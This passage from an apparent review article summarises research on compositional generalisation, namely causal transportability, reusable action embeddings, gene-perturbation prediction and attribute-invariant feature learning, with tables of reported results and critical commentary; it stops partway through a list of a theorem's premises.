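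*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example that complicates the advice to predict from causes. Ten binary variables and hidden noise determine a label. The noise can be inferred almost perfectly from a variable $W$ in two source domains but not in the target. Another variable $Z$ is an effect of the label and usually equals it, through a mechanism that is the same in every domain.

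| Inputs to the classifier | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses only an effect performs best in the target domain, because the diagram marks that effect's mechanism as stable. When the diagram and the source data do not determine a classifier's error in the target domain, Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate the highest error compatible with both.

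Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, extend the theory to mechanisms that appear in new places. In their simplest example, the inputs are three digits, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. The label is $X_1-X_2$ in the source domain and $X_3-X_2$ in the target, both modulo 10 and with some noise. The relation between the label and every subset of the digits changes across domains, so a search for an invariant predictor fails. But both domains use subtraction. Someone who knows which digits matter in each domain, and in which order, can therefore learn subtraction from the source data and apply it to the other pair of digits without any target data.

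A target may also need several mechanisms in sequence, which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call a circuit. For example, one can compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking their maximum, minimum and difference. A source domain that contains these three operations is then enough, even if no source variable is a greatest common divisor. Suppose the circuit has $K$ steps and $k$ of them match a mechanism in the source. With $N$ source examples and $n$ target examples, the excess error is at most of order

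$$\frac{k\,v^{c+1}}{\epsilon^2N}+\frac{(K-k)\,v^{c+1}}{\epsilon\,n},$$

where $v$ is the number of values each variable can take, $c$ is the largest number of inputs to a step, and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the probability of any combination of values. If every step has a match, the second term disappears and a large source dataset is enough. A single unmatched step makes the error depend on the number of target examples.

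This guarantee requires the causal graphs of both domains and a list of which target steps match which source mechanisms. It also assumes no hidden confounders and a positive probability for every combination of values in both domains. Because no combination of values is unseen, this setting excludes compositional shift among the variables themselves, and only the arrangement of the mechanisms is new.

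If the graphs and matches are unknown, a small amount of target data can replace them. The method builds a predictor for every possible set of graphs and matches, then keeps the one that does best on held-out target examples. With three digits, there are at most 98 predictors. For a target with $T$ variables and $n$ target examples, the search adds an error of order $\sqrt{T^3\log T/n}$, so the number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of the circuit's size. For numbers up to about 1,000, computing the divisor takes about 3,000 steps by subtraction, but only about 30 if the source also contains the remainder operation. The cubes of these sizes are 27 billion and 27,000, so one extra operation in the source can determine whether adaptation is practical.

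Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested this on artificial sequences of digits. When the target examples included all intermediate results, the search needed about five of them to match a method that was given the true graphs. In another test, where the examples included only the inputs and the label, it needed about 15. But that target had no intermediate steps, so the test does not show that the search can find a longer circuit from inputs and labels alone. When the last operation was a multiplication that did not occur in the source, the source data gave no advantage.

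A harder test used the greatest common divisor of two digits, with a source of 15 variables that included the maximum, minimum and remainder. After about 20 worked examples, the search performed almost as well as the method given the true graphs. Training on target data alone still performed clearly worse after 1,000. The full search becomes impractical for large circuits, and a neural version that avoids it closed only about half of that gap with 1,000 examples.

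### New arrangements of objects

Even the number of variables in a street scene changes from one image to the next. Ejaz and Bareinboim showed with their traffic-light example that data from some layouts cannot determine what happens in a new one. They address this with a relational causal graph, which describes types of object instead of individual objects. It specifies, for example, that a signal affects a car only if it controls that car, and that a pedestrian affects a car only if the pedestrian is in its path. All cars share one braking mechanism. The user must supply these links, mark any possible hidden confounders, and know how the objects in each scene are related.

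The mechanism for a car in a training scene then carries over to a car in a new scene if neither car's braking has a hidden confounder and the training car could receive every input that the new car can. This is nearly the same condition as in *Learning by Analogy*, but with a known graph. A training car with one signal and two pedestrians is enough for any new car with the same number of each, whatever else is in the scene.

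A new car with two signals fails this condition if every training car had at most one. The graph can solve this if it also specifies how signals combine. If a car responds only to whether any of its signals shows "walk", the input is a single yes-or-no value, and both values appeared in training. This assumption makes it possible to predict the unseen case, as additivity did for tables with missing entries.

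Ejaz and Bareinboim built neural networks that follow such a graph and trained them on 10,000 samples from each simulated layout. The task was to estimate the probability that a car brakes if someone makes all the pedestrians in its path cross. They made the task harder by leaving out the rule for combining signals. In cases where the data determine the answer according to the theory, the networks' squared error was often about a hundredth of that of networks without the relations or without the causal graph. A model trained on a layout with at most one signal per car did well on a new car with one signal but badly on a car with two. Adding a second training layout restored its accuracy.

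The networks can also detect when the data do not determine an answer. The method trains two models to fit the source data, one while minimising the answer and the other while maximising it. In tests that added a third car to a two-car scene, the two answers converged for a question whose answer the data determined and stayed far apart for one whose answer they did not. Unlike ordinary ensemble training, this method deliberately pushes the models' answers apart. But both models must obey the given graph, so a mistake in the graph can still produce a confident wrong answer.

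## Representing actions and perturbations as reusable changes

Opening a door and opening a drawer both turn something closed into something open. If a model represents "opening" as one change that applies to any object, it can recognise a drawer being opened after seeing only doors and cupboards opened. Biologists would like to do the same with perturbations, which are interventions on a cell such as switching a gene on or off. They might then be able to use effects they have already measured to predict what a perturbation does in a new type of cell or in combination with a second perturbation.

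### Before-and-after pairs

The benchmark *Causal Triplet* tests this idea on images. Each example has one picture taken before an action and one taken after it, and the model must predict the action from the two. The simulated part has 100,000 image pairs from 10,000 computer-generated homes, with 24 types of object and seven actions: open, close, turn on, turn off, clean, dirty and break. The real part has 2,632 pairs from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of videos that people filmed in their kitchens with body-worn cameras.

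Ideally, the pictures before and after an action would differ only in what the action changed, but in the kitchen videos the camera also moves and hands hide objects. *Causal Triplet* calls such pairs "actionable counterfactuals" because a person or robot can deliberately change one object but cannot hold everything else fixed.

The benchmark withholds data in two ways. In the compositional split, the same types of object occur in training and test, but with different actions. In the systematic split, the test objects never occur in training, so they are unseen attribute values. Both splits use 60% of the data for training, 20% for testing on new images like those in training, and 20% for testing under the shift.

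The standard model uses ResNet-18 to turn each of the two pictures into a list of 64 numbers. A small network combines the two lists into a 64-number action embedding, and a linear classifier predicts the action from it.

### Two regularisers

*Causal Triplet* compares standard training with two added penalties. These are the percentages of correct predictions on simulated images that show a single object:

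| Training | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs | Familiar objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 36 ± 13 | 94 | 48 ± 8 |
| With independence regulariser | 95 | 41 ± 15 | 94 | 50 ± 9 |
| With sparsity regulariser | 96 | 47 ± 18 | 94 | 54 ± 7 |

The independence regulariser removes information about the object from the action embedding. A second classifier learns to predict the object from the embedding, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. The rest of the network minimises $\mathcal L_a-\lambda_i\mathcal L_o$, where $\mathcal L_a$ is the loss for predicting the action and $\mathcal L_o$ is the loss for predicting the object. The regulariser follows from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, since the effect of opening something should not depend on which things people usually open.

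The penalty is slightly too strict, however, because it applies across all actions at once, whereas Atzmon and colleagues compared features only among images with the same label. If people turn on lamps but never cupboards, the action "turn on" gives information about the object, so an embedding that identifies the action perfectly cannot be independent of the object.

The sparsity regulariser divides the representation of each picture into blocks and assigns some of them to each action. Opening and closing share a block, for example. It then penalises changes in all the other blocks:

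$$\mathcal L_s=\sum_{k\notin\Omega_a}\|e^k-\tilde e^k\|.$$

Here $e^k$ and $\tilde e^k$ are block $k$ before and after the action, and $\Omega_a$ is the set of blocks that action $a$ may change. This setup is based on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that an intervention changes only a few of the mechanisms in a system.

Both penalties need extra labels. The independence penalty requires knowing that the object is the source of the spurious correlation and labelling it in every training example. The sparsity penalty requires specifying which actions affect the same property, which is easy for the simulated actions, since most come in opposite pairs, but much harder for ordinary video.

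The evidence that either penalty helps with unseen pairs is weak, because the spreads of 13 to 18 points overlap heavily. Each run used a different random split, so part of the spread comes from some splits being harder than others. If the spreads are standard deviations over the ten runs and the runs are independent, the 11-point gain from sparsity is only about 1.6 standard errors. Comparing the methods split by split might show whether the penalties help, but *Causal Triplet* doesn't report results for each split.

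Unseen objects were easier than unseen pairs of familiar objects and actions, probably because a familiar object can mislead the model. If drawers only ever close in training, the model can learn to associate drawers with "close", but it has no such association for an object it has never seen. The model also never has to name the object, unlike in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, where models almost always failed on unseen values.

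### Guessing the action from the object

To check whether the standard model relied on the object, *Causal Triplet* froze the model and trained a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the object from the action embedding. The probe was correct on about 87% of test images, so the embedding contained a great deal of information about the object. The low accuracy on unseen pairs suggests that the model used this information to choose an action, though the probe alone cannot show this.

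*Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using combinations of verb and object in real videos. In its training set, each verb went almost entirely with one object, and CLIP was then tested on other combinations. CLIP still recognised the objects well, but it got the verbs right less often than random guessing would. A model that had merely failed to learn about motion would score at about chance, so CLIP must have been using the object to pick the wrong verb.

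Objects are also easier to learn than verbs. When Ahn and colleagues trained a network from scratch on all 100 combinations of ten verbs and ten objects, it learned the objects faster and more accurately. A single frame is often enough to identify an object, but telling opening from closing takes several frames in the right order. Pretraining on video reduced the problem, but an existing recognition method built on InternVideo2, a video-pretrained model, still confused opening with closing in unseen combinations.

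The proposed remedy has two parts. One pastes an object from one video into the moving regions of another, which creates rough training examples of missing combinations. The other penalises the network if its features for a video stay similar when the frame order changes. Together they improved accuracy on unseen combinations in two datasets.

### Scenes with several objects

A model given a view of a whole room has to find the object that changed before it can recognise the action. *Causal Triplet* tested this only on the systematic split, so the following percentages are for unseen objects, not unseen pairs.

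| Scenes | Representation | Familiar objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | ResNet-18, whole image | 83 | 30 |
| | ResNet-18 with the true object mask | 90 | 42 |
| | Slots, averaged | 49 | 15 |
| | Slots, all pairs compared | 51 | 19 |
| | Slots, matched across images | 66 | 21 |
| Kitchen | ResNet-18, whole image | 42 | 17 |
| | CLIP, whole image | 45 | 24 |
| | GroupViT regions, averaged | 47 | 24 |
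| | GroupViT regions, all pairs compared | 50 | 26 |
| | GroupViT regions, matched | 52 | 27 |

The simulator provides a true mask of the object that changed, marking exactly which pixels belong to it. Weakening the features outside this mask raised accuracy on unseen objects by 12 points. This shows how much a model could gain from a perfect mask, which no real system would have.

Learned objects were much less useful. A version of Slot Attention divided each image into 15 slots. The best variant compared each slot with its closest match in the other image, which worked better than averaging the slots but still scored below the ordinary ResNet-18. The slots were poor, as their blurry reconstructions showed. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers trained ResNet-18 on the task but kept the slot encoder fixed.

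In the kitchen scenes, all the encoders were pretrained and kept fixed. One was GroupViT, a vision model trained on images paired with text to group pixels into regions. Matching its regions scored only three points higher than averaging them, whereas replacing ResNet-18 with CLIP raised the score by seven points.

### Subtracting one picture from the other

Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent the action by a simple subtraction. If $\phi$ is the encoder, $x$ the picture before the action and $\tilde x$ the picture after it, the delta embedding is

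$$\delta=\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x).$$

Anything the encoder represents identically in both pictures cancels out. The classifier receives only $\delta$, whereas the standard model in *Causal Triplet* combines the full features of both pictures, including the object's.

Subtraction alone does not make opening a door look like opening a box. Alimisis and Diou therefore call $\delta$ a causal delta embedding only if it has three properties. It must be independent of the parts of the scene that the action leaves alone, it must have few nonzero entries, and it must be the same for every object. The training loss is

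$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+2\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}+\mathcal L_{\text{sparsity}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting the action. For a batch of $B$ examples, the other two terms are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac1{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s(\delta_i,\delta_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne i}e^{s(\delta_i,\delta_j)/\tau}},\qquad
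\mathcal L_{\text{sparsity}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|\delta_i\|_1.$$

$P(i)$ contains the other examples in the batch with the same action as example $i$, $s$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and $\tau=0.07$. The contrastive term makes "open door" and "open box" point in a similar direction and moves both away from "close door". The sparsity term sums the absolute values of the entries, which pushes most of them towards zero. Neither term needs object labels or a list of the properties each action affects.

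For scenes with several objects, a second version of the method subtracts the two pictures patch by patch and applies the loss to the four patches that changed most.

The next table gives the percentages for single-object images. All the networks except ResNet-18 are vision transformers. DINO and MAE were pretrained on images without labels, and CLIP on web images with captions.

| Method | Network | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs | Unseen objects |
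|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ResNet-18 | 96 | 36 ± 13 | 48 ± 8 |
| Standard training | DINO | 95 | 34 ± 27 | 47 ± 11 |
| Independence regulariser | DINO | 95 | 38 ± 26 | 49 ± 1 |
| Sparsity regulariser | DINO | 96 | 34 ± 27 | 39 ± 4 |
| Delta embeddings | DINO | 96 | 91 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| Delta embeddings | MAE | 96 | 95 ± 1 | 71 ± 2 |
| Delta embeddings | CLIP | 97 | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 2 |

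The improvement on unseen pairs is far too large for the spreads to explain, unlike the gains from the two regularisers. The earlier regularisers also gained little or nothing from the newer network, and the sparsity regulariser did worse with it on both kinds of shift.

In scenes with several objects, the method did best with CLIP, scoring 48% on unseen objects in the simulated rooms and 34% in the kitchens. The previous bests were 42% and 27%. The 42% result used the true object mask but the weaker ResNet-18, and the spreads of six and seven points overlap. In the kitchens, Alimisis and Diou trained the whole network, whereas earlier work kept the encoder fixed. They also filtered the kitchen images with their own object detector, so the test images may differ slightly from those used before.

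### The backbone and the causal terms

A pretrained network that serves as the starting point for a new task is called a backbone. For unseen objects, the results make it possible to separate the contribution of the backbone from that of the method:

| Backbone | Method | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 48 |
| ResNet-18 | Delta embeddings | 45 |
| DINO | Standard training | 47 |
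| DINO | Subtraction, cross-entropy only | 67 |
| DINO | With the sparsity term | 68 |
| DINO | With the contrastive term | 73 |
| DINO | With both terms | 75 |

The stronger backbone, DINO, made no difference by itself. With DINO, switching to subtraction gained 20 points, and the two causal terms added eight more, mostly through the contrastive term. With ResNet-18, the whole method did no better than standard training. Alimisis and Diou attribute most of the improvement to their method, but judging by the table, it needed both the method and the backbone. This may be because subtraction helps only if the backbone already represents "open" in a similar way for different objects.

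The ResNet-18 result comes from an appendix whose experiments used less of the dataset, so it may be too low. In another of those experiments, the causal terms raised accuracy on unseen objects from 21% to 33%, so they may matter more when data is scarce. Alimisis and Diou also chose the loss weights by comparing accuracy on unseen objects, which makes the final scores somewhat optimistic. They give no such breakdown for the compositional split, where the improvement was largest.

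In the simulated data, opposite actions also had exactly opposite embeddings, with a cosine similarity of −1.0 between "open" and "close". Much of this follows from the subtraction, because swapping the two pictures reverses the sign of $\delta$. In the kitchens, "open" and "close" still had opposite embeddings, but "add" and "remove" had a similarity of 0.19.

Another test added the average embedding of an action to a new object's representation from before the action. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the object's true representation after the action. This score would be weaker evidence if the before and after representations were already similar, and the paper does not report how similar they were.

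Representing each action with a single vector also discards information if the action changes different objects in different ways. *Causal Triplet* notes that opening a fridge can look different from opening a book, much as "young" looks different on a tree and on a dog.

### Perturbations as shifts of a hidden state

Subtraction requires observations of the same thing before and after the change. Biologists often cannot get these, because measuring a cell's gene activity by RNA sequencing destroys the cell. They can only compare treated cells with a separate population of untreated ones.

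*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* assumes that each perturbation moves a cell's hidden state by a fixed vector:

$$z^{\text{pert}}=z^{\text{base}}+Wa,\qquad x=f(z^{\text{pert}}).$$

The label $a$ has a 1 for each perturbation applied and a 0 for each one that is not. Each column of $W$ is the shift in the hidden state that one perturbation causes, and the decoder $f$ turns the hidden state into the measurements $x$. Two perturbations together move the hidden state by the sum of their shifts, but their effects on the measurements may not add up because $f$ can be nonlinear.

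The populations determine the hidden states and the shifts, up to a rotation or reflection, under three main conditions:

- **Invertible decoder:** $f$ is smooth, and different hidden states always give different measurements.
- **Gaussian states:** the hidden states of unperturbed cells follow a Gaussian distribution.
- **Sufficient diversity:** if the hidden state has $d$ dimensions, the training conditions shift it in $d$ independent directions relative to a reference condition.

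The number $d$ must also be known. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for prediction, because the learned decoder reverses any rotation or reflection.

The proof compares how likely a given cell is under two conditions. Let $a_0$ be the label of the reference condition, usually untreated cells, and $a_e$ the label of another training condition. Their hidden states follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape and different centres, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is linear in $z$. Suppose a second model, with shifts $\widetilde W$, fits the same data, and let $h$ translate hidden states from the first model to the second. The ratio must be the same in both models, so

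$$(a_e-a_0)^\top W^\top z=(a_e-a_0)^\top\widetilde W^\top h(z)+\text{constant}.$$

With $d$ independent directions, these equations force $h$ to be linear up to a constant offset. The hidden states have the same spread in every direction under both models, so the linear part of $h$ must be a rotation or reflection.

For a new combination $a_{\text{test}}$, the model's prediction is correct if

$$a_{\text{test}}-a_0\in\operatorname{span}\{a_e-a_0\}.$$

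The new label must be a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that sum to one. This is the same kind of condition as the discrete affine hull in compositional risk minimisation. For two genes, $(1,1)=(1,0)+(0,1)-(0,0)$, so untreated cells and the two single perturbations are enough to predict the double perturbation.

Here is an example with a decoder from the paper's simulations, $f(z)=e^{z_1}(\cos z_2,\sin z_2)$. Perturbation A shifts the hidden state by $(1,0)$ and perturbation B shifts it by $(0,1)$. For a cell that starts at $(0,0)$, the results are:

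| Perturbation | Hidden state | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| A | (1, 0) | (2.72, 0.00) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.54, 0.84) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | (1.47, 2.29) |

Adding the two changes in the measurements would predict $(2.26, 0.84)$ for the double perturbation, but the correct value is $(1.47, 2.29)$. Two perturbations can therefore appear to interact in the measurements even when their effects simply add in the hidden space.

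Prior knowledge can extend the method to perturbations that never occurred in training. Suppose a database describes each gene by a vector, and gene C's vector equals gene A's plus a fifth of gene B's. If shifts depend linearly on these vectors, the shift for C equals the shift for A plus a fifth of the shift for B.

### Experiments with latent shifts

The paper's method, the perturbation distribution autoencoder (PDAE), learns an encoder, the shifts and a decoder together. It trains by turning one population into another:

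1. Encode cells from condition $e$.
2. Add $W(a_h-a_e)$, which undoes the shifts of condition $e$ and applies those of condition $h$.
3. Decode the result.
4. Penalise any difference between the resulting distribution and the real cells of condition $h$.

The simulated training data contained untreated cells and three single perturbations with shifts of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The table shows the distance between the predicted and true average measurements for new perturbations. The compositional perturbation autoencoder (CPA) is an earlier method that also adds shifts in a hidden space.

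| Method | Hidden states within the training range | Hidden states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the measurements | 0.131 | 0.524 |
| CPA | 0.516 | 1.132 |
| PDAE | 0.012 | 0.090 |

Combining the first two perturbations moves the cells to around $(1,1)$. The third perturbation also puts them there, so the decoder was trained on such states. Combining the first and third moves them to around $(2,1)$, where the decoder had no training data. The extrapolation condition holds and PDAE finds the right hidden position in both cases, but in the second its decoder produces a distribution that only partly matches the true one. The theory doesn't predict this problem because Gaussian distributions have positive density everywhere, while a finite sample covers only part of the space.

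The advantage disappeared on real cells. One dataset, from Norman and colleagues, contains about 88,600 leukaemia cells in which the experimenters activated one or two genes, with 131 pairs in total. PDAE did better there than earlier deep-learning methods but only about as well as linear regression on the measurements. In a second dataset, with 158 pairs of suppressed genes, PDAE matched linear regression or did slightly worse, and every method was far from the best achievable accuracy. Noise may be a reason, since PDAE also lost its lead in very noisy simulations.

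The regression had a small advantage over the usual baseline of adding up single-gene effects, because it could also learn from the gene pairs in the training set, which were a quarter of all the pairs. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* recommends that future studies compare against the regression.

### When perturbations interact

The guarantee fails if two perturbations together move the hidden state by something other than the sum of their shifts. If the true shift is $w_A+w_B+v$, data from untreated cells and single perturbations are the same for every value of $v$. Similarly, in the example of the two chemical elements, the measurements could not determine the product term. Measuring the pair would reveal $v$, but under this model it would not help determine the interactions of other pairs.

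Biologists usually measure the interaction directly in gene activity. Zhang (2026), in *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN*, defines it as

$$R_{AB}=\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_A-\Delta_B,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change from untreated cells. These interactions are large. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, found that they amounted to 68% of the total effect in the Norman data and 104% on average in another dataset. Measurement noise probably inflates both figures, because it adds to $R_{AB}$ even if the true effects are additive.

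A more flexible model will not necessarily predict interactions, even when they are large. Gao compared eight methods on unseen pairs of genes, and no neural network consistently beat simple addition. GEARS, a network that uses a graph of related genes, did worse than addition in all 75 evaluations on the Norman data. For the genes *CEBPE* and *CEBPA*, its error was 0.096, against 0.036 for addition. Part of GEARS's error came from the graph of genes that tend to be active together. Removing that graph lowered the average error from 0.034 to 0.023, still above the 0.014 for addition.

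Zhang had much more success with the same two genes, using a model called GrnPFN that predicts $R_{AB}$ from the effects of single perturbations. The model was trained on 140,000 simulated experiments with random gene networks. Its prediction for *CEBPA* and *CEBPE*, made without any measured pairs from the Norman cells, had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the measured interaction. This was the highest score among the eight strong interactions that Zhang examined, and the lowest was 0.65. Zhang had also used these cells while developing the simulator. On a new experiment that combined gene suppression with a cancer drug, the model scored 0.42 without measured pairs, compared with 0.32 for a method trained on other real experiments. The simulator supplies the missing assumption about how perturbations combine, for example that two genes acting on the same target can saturate it.

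Tests of interactions can give falsely high scores if the same cells provide both the input and the target. The formula subtracts $\Delta_A$, so the cells' noise appears in both with opposite signs. One rule assumed that a drug-like signal completely cancelled the effect of switching off a gene. In one dataset, it scored 0.899 with shared cells and −0.006 with separate cells. Zhang therefore used different cells for the inputs, the training targets and the test targets.

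A reusable change also need not be a fixed vector. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, learn a function for each perturbation that takes the current state of a cell and predicts the new one. For two genes, they apply the functions $F_A$ and $F_B$ one after the other, in both orders, and average the results:

$$F_{AB}(x)=\tfrac12\big[F_B(F_A(x))+F_A(F_B(x))\big].$$

The second perturbation can then have a different effect because the first has already changed the cell. The model was trained only on single perturbations, although 20 pairs were used in choosing when to stop training. On 111 other pairs from the Norman data, its predictions matched both the measured changes and the average levels of gene activity more closely than the sum of the single-gene effects did. This was also true for pairs whose effects were far from additive.

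Bendidi and colleagues also tested whether a change carries over between types of cell. They withheld 611 gene perturbations from the training data for a line of liver cells but kept the same perturbations in lines of immune or retinal cells. The training data still included each gene and each cell line, so only the combinations were new. The model's predictions matched the pattern of changes in the liver cells better than the changes measured in the other lines did, which suggests that a perturbation's effect depends partly on the cell. In cell lines absent from the predictor's training data, the model distinguished perturbations better than the other models tested, but predicting the actual levels of gene activity remained difficult.

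## Separate features for each attribute, and the effect of pretraining

Delta embeddings remove an object's identity by subtracting one picture from another. A classifier that receives a single picture cannot do this, so it must learn features for each attribute that don't depend on the other attributes.

Camposampiero and colleagues call this aim attribute invariance. Let $f_i(x)$ be a network's score for attribute $i$, and let $\mathfrak G_j$ contain the transformations of an image that change attribute $j$. The score is attribute invariant if

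$$f_i(\mathfrak g\cdot x)=f_i(x)\qquad\text{for every }\mathfrak g\in\mathfrak G_j\text{ and every }j\neq i.$$

For example, the score for "cube" should not change when a red cube turns blue. If a network has this property and recognises a red cube, it also recognises a cube in a colour it has only seen on spheres.

### One network or several

Camposampiero and colleagues compared three designs, all based on ResNet-18:

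- **Shared network:** one network computes a single set of features and predicts every attribute from them.
- **Separate networks:** each attribute has a complete network of its own.
- **Attribute Invariant Network (AIN):** each attribute has its own small encoder $h_i$ and classifier $g_i$, with a large shared body $m$ between them, so $f_i(x)=g_i(m(h_i(x)))$.

In the experiments, only the first convolutional layer of the AIN's image encoder was separate for each attribute. The image passes through the remaining layers, which are shared, once per attribute, so the design saves parameters but not much computation.

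The table gives the percentage of test images with every attribute correct. These splits use a similarity index of $c=1$, where a test image may share only one attribute value with the closest training image.

| | Shared network | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
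| Reported extra parameters | 0% | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

The AIN achieved all of the gain from separate networks on CLEVR, most of it on I-RAVEN and Cars3D, and less than half on MPI3D. It is also far smaller than the separate networks. The 300–600% reported for them may be their total size relative to one network rather than the increase, because the tasks had three to six attributes and using one network per attribute should add only about 200–500%.

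Size alone does not explain the gains. ResNet-152 is a shared network with about five times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but it scored only 40% on I-RAVEN and 46% on MPI3D.

The advantage of separate networks shrinks on easier splits. On dSprites at $c=3$, they scored 97% and the shared ResNet-18 scored 98%.

### What the gradient theorem proves

Camposampiero and colleagues support the AIN with a theorem about gradients, the signals that tell each part of a network how to change during training. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the encoder for attribute $i$, then

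$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell\big(y_j,f_j(x)\big)=0\qquad\text{for every }j\neq i.$$

The network is designed not to use the shape encoder to predict colour, so the loss for colour never changes that encoder. The theorem shows that the gradient for the shape encoder changes when a transformation changes the shape, because the correct label changes too.

The theorem does not establish attribute invariance, which is a property of the network's output. The shape encoder still receives the whole image, including its colours, and using them can lower the shape loss. If the training images showed only yellow apples and green bananas, the shape encoder could rely entirely on colour and the theorem would still hold. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither the AIN nor separate networks guarantee independence between attributes.

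Separate networks can achieve little when attributes are strongly correlated, as they are in Waterbirds. In the tests by Mahajan and colleagues, standard training predicted only the type of bird, so that attribute already had its own network. Worst-group accuracy was still only 38% when waterbirds on land were missing. The attributes are much less correlated in the table's splits, which may be why separate networks help there.

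### Why disentangled features are not enough

A representation is disentangled if different parts of it encode different attributes. The evidence is mixed on whether such representations help models recombine attributes, though they seem ideal for it. Camposampiero and colleagues report that Milton Montero and colleagues studied unsupervised and object-based models and found that more disentangled models did not necessarily generalise better to new combinations. Other researchers found benefits in specific settings. More recent work attributes failures to memorised combinations and shortcuts, which can occur even when the representation has the right structure.

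Such failures have at least two possible causes. An encoder may separate the attributes in training images but mix them in new combinations, as Slot Attention did in the sprite experiments. The part of the model that uses the features may also combine them wrongly. In Sevi and Laulainen's example with two chemical elements, the inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$ are perfectly separate, but the training data cannot determine the effect of their product.

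### Aligning classes and domains

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, treat an object's class and its domain, such as photograph or sketch, as two attributes. They constrain a pretrained network's features, aiming to put those for class and those for domain in orthogonal subspaces, where every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. A linear classifier that uses only the class subspace can then ignore the domain.

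Compositional Feature Alignment (CFA) has two stages. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, scaled to length one.

1. Keep the encoder $\Phi$ fixed and train two linear classifiers, $W_1$ for the class and $W_2$ for the domain, under the constraint $W_1W_2^\top=0$.
2. Keep both classifiers fixed and fine-tune the encoder, so that the features move towards the directions chosen in the first stage.

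Both stages minimise a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses for class and domain. Under some conditions, including a feature space with at least as many dimensions as there are classes and domains together, Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible features in the second stage have the form

$$z=W_1^\top a_y+W_2^\top b_e.$$

The features follow an additive rule with one term per attribute. The vector $a_y$ depends only on the class $y$, and the vector $b_e$ depends only on the domain $e$.

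The proof treats the features of each training image as numbers that training can set freely, so it does not describe how an encoder handles a new image. Wang and colleagues state that even perfect alignment on the training data does not guarantee the same structure for unseen pairs. In their experiments, they gave the domain loss zero weight in the second stage to save computation. The domain labels therefore affected only the choice of class directions in the first stage, and the encoder was not trained on the theorem's full objective.

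To test the method, Wang and colleagues built CG-Bench from four existing datasets. Office-Home and DomainNet contain objects in different visual styles, iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and FMoW contains satellite images. Every class and every domain occurs in training, but some combinations of the two do not.

The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, except for FMoW, where it shows accuracy on the worst region. "Classifier first" trains a linear classifier before fine-tuning the whole network, without domain labels or the orthogonality constraint. "Averaged" means the final weights are the mean of the weights before and after fine-tuning.

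| Pretrained model | Method | Office-Home | DomainNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No fine-tuning | 50.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| | Fine-tuning | 51.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 38.7 |
| | Classifier first | 43.9 | 5.3 | 17.0 | 40.2 |
| | CFA | 54.3 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 41.6 |
| | CFA, averaged | 56.9 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 36.6 |
| DINOv2 | Fine-tuning | 38.6 | 5.3 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| | Classifier first | 38.2 | 5.1 | 23.1 | 37.4 |
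| | CFA | 39.2 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 38.5 |
| | CFA, averaged | 40.4 | 6.4 | 23.8 | 34.3 |

CFA improved CLIP by two to three points over ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. With DINOv2, CFA gave a large gain only on iWildCam, and training the classifier first gave the same gain without domain labels. Averaging the weights helped on three datasets and hurt on FMoW.

The method needs few domain labels. On Office-Home with CLIP, using only 10% of them lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 53.4%. Domains are easy to recognise, and a linear classifier trained on that 10% identified them correctly 82% of the time.

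Wang and colleagues withheld the 20% of DomainNet pairs on which CLIP did worst before fine-tuning. CLIP therefore started at 62% on the pairs kept for training and 7% on the withheld ones. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 82% and 7.5%, but much of the gap between seen and unseen pairs reflects drawings that were already hard for CLIP to recognise.

### When linear, orthogonal features are necessary

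CFA imposes an additive, orthogonal structure because it should help. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that, under a strict definition of compositional generalisation, a model must have this structure. The theorem concerns a fixed encoder and linear classifiers trained on its output, with one classifier for each two-valued attribute. It has three premises:

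- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the feature space gets that combination of labels.
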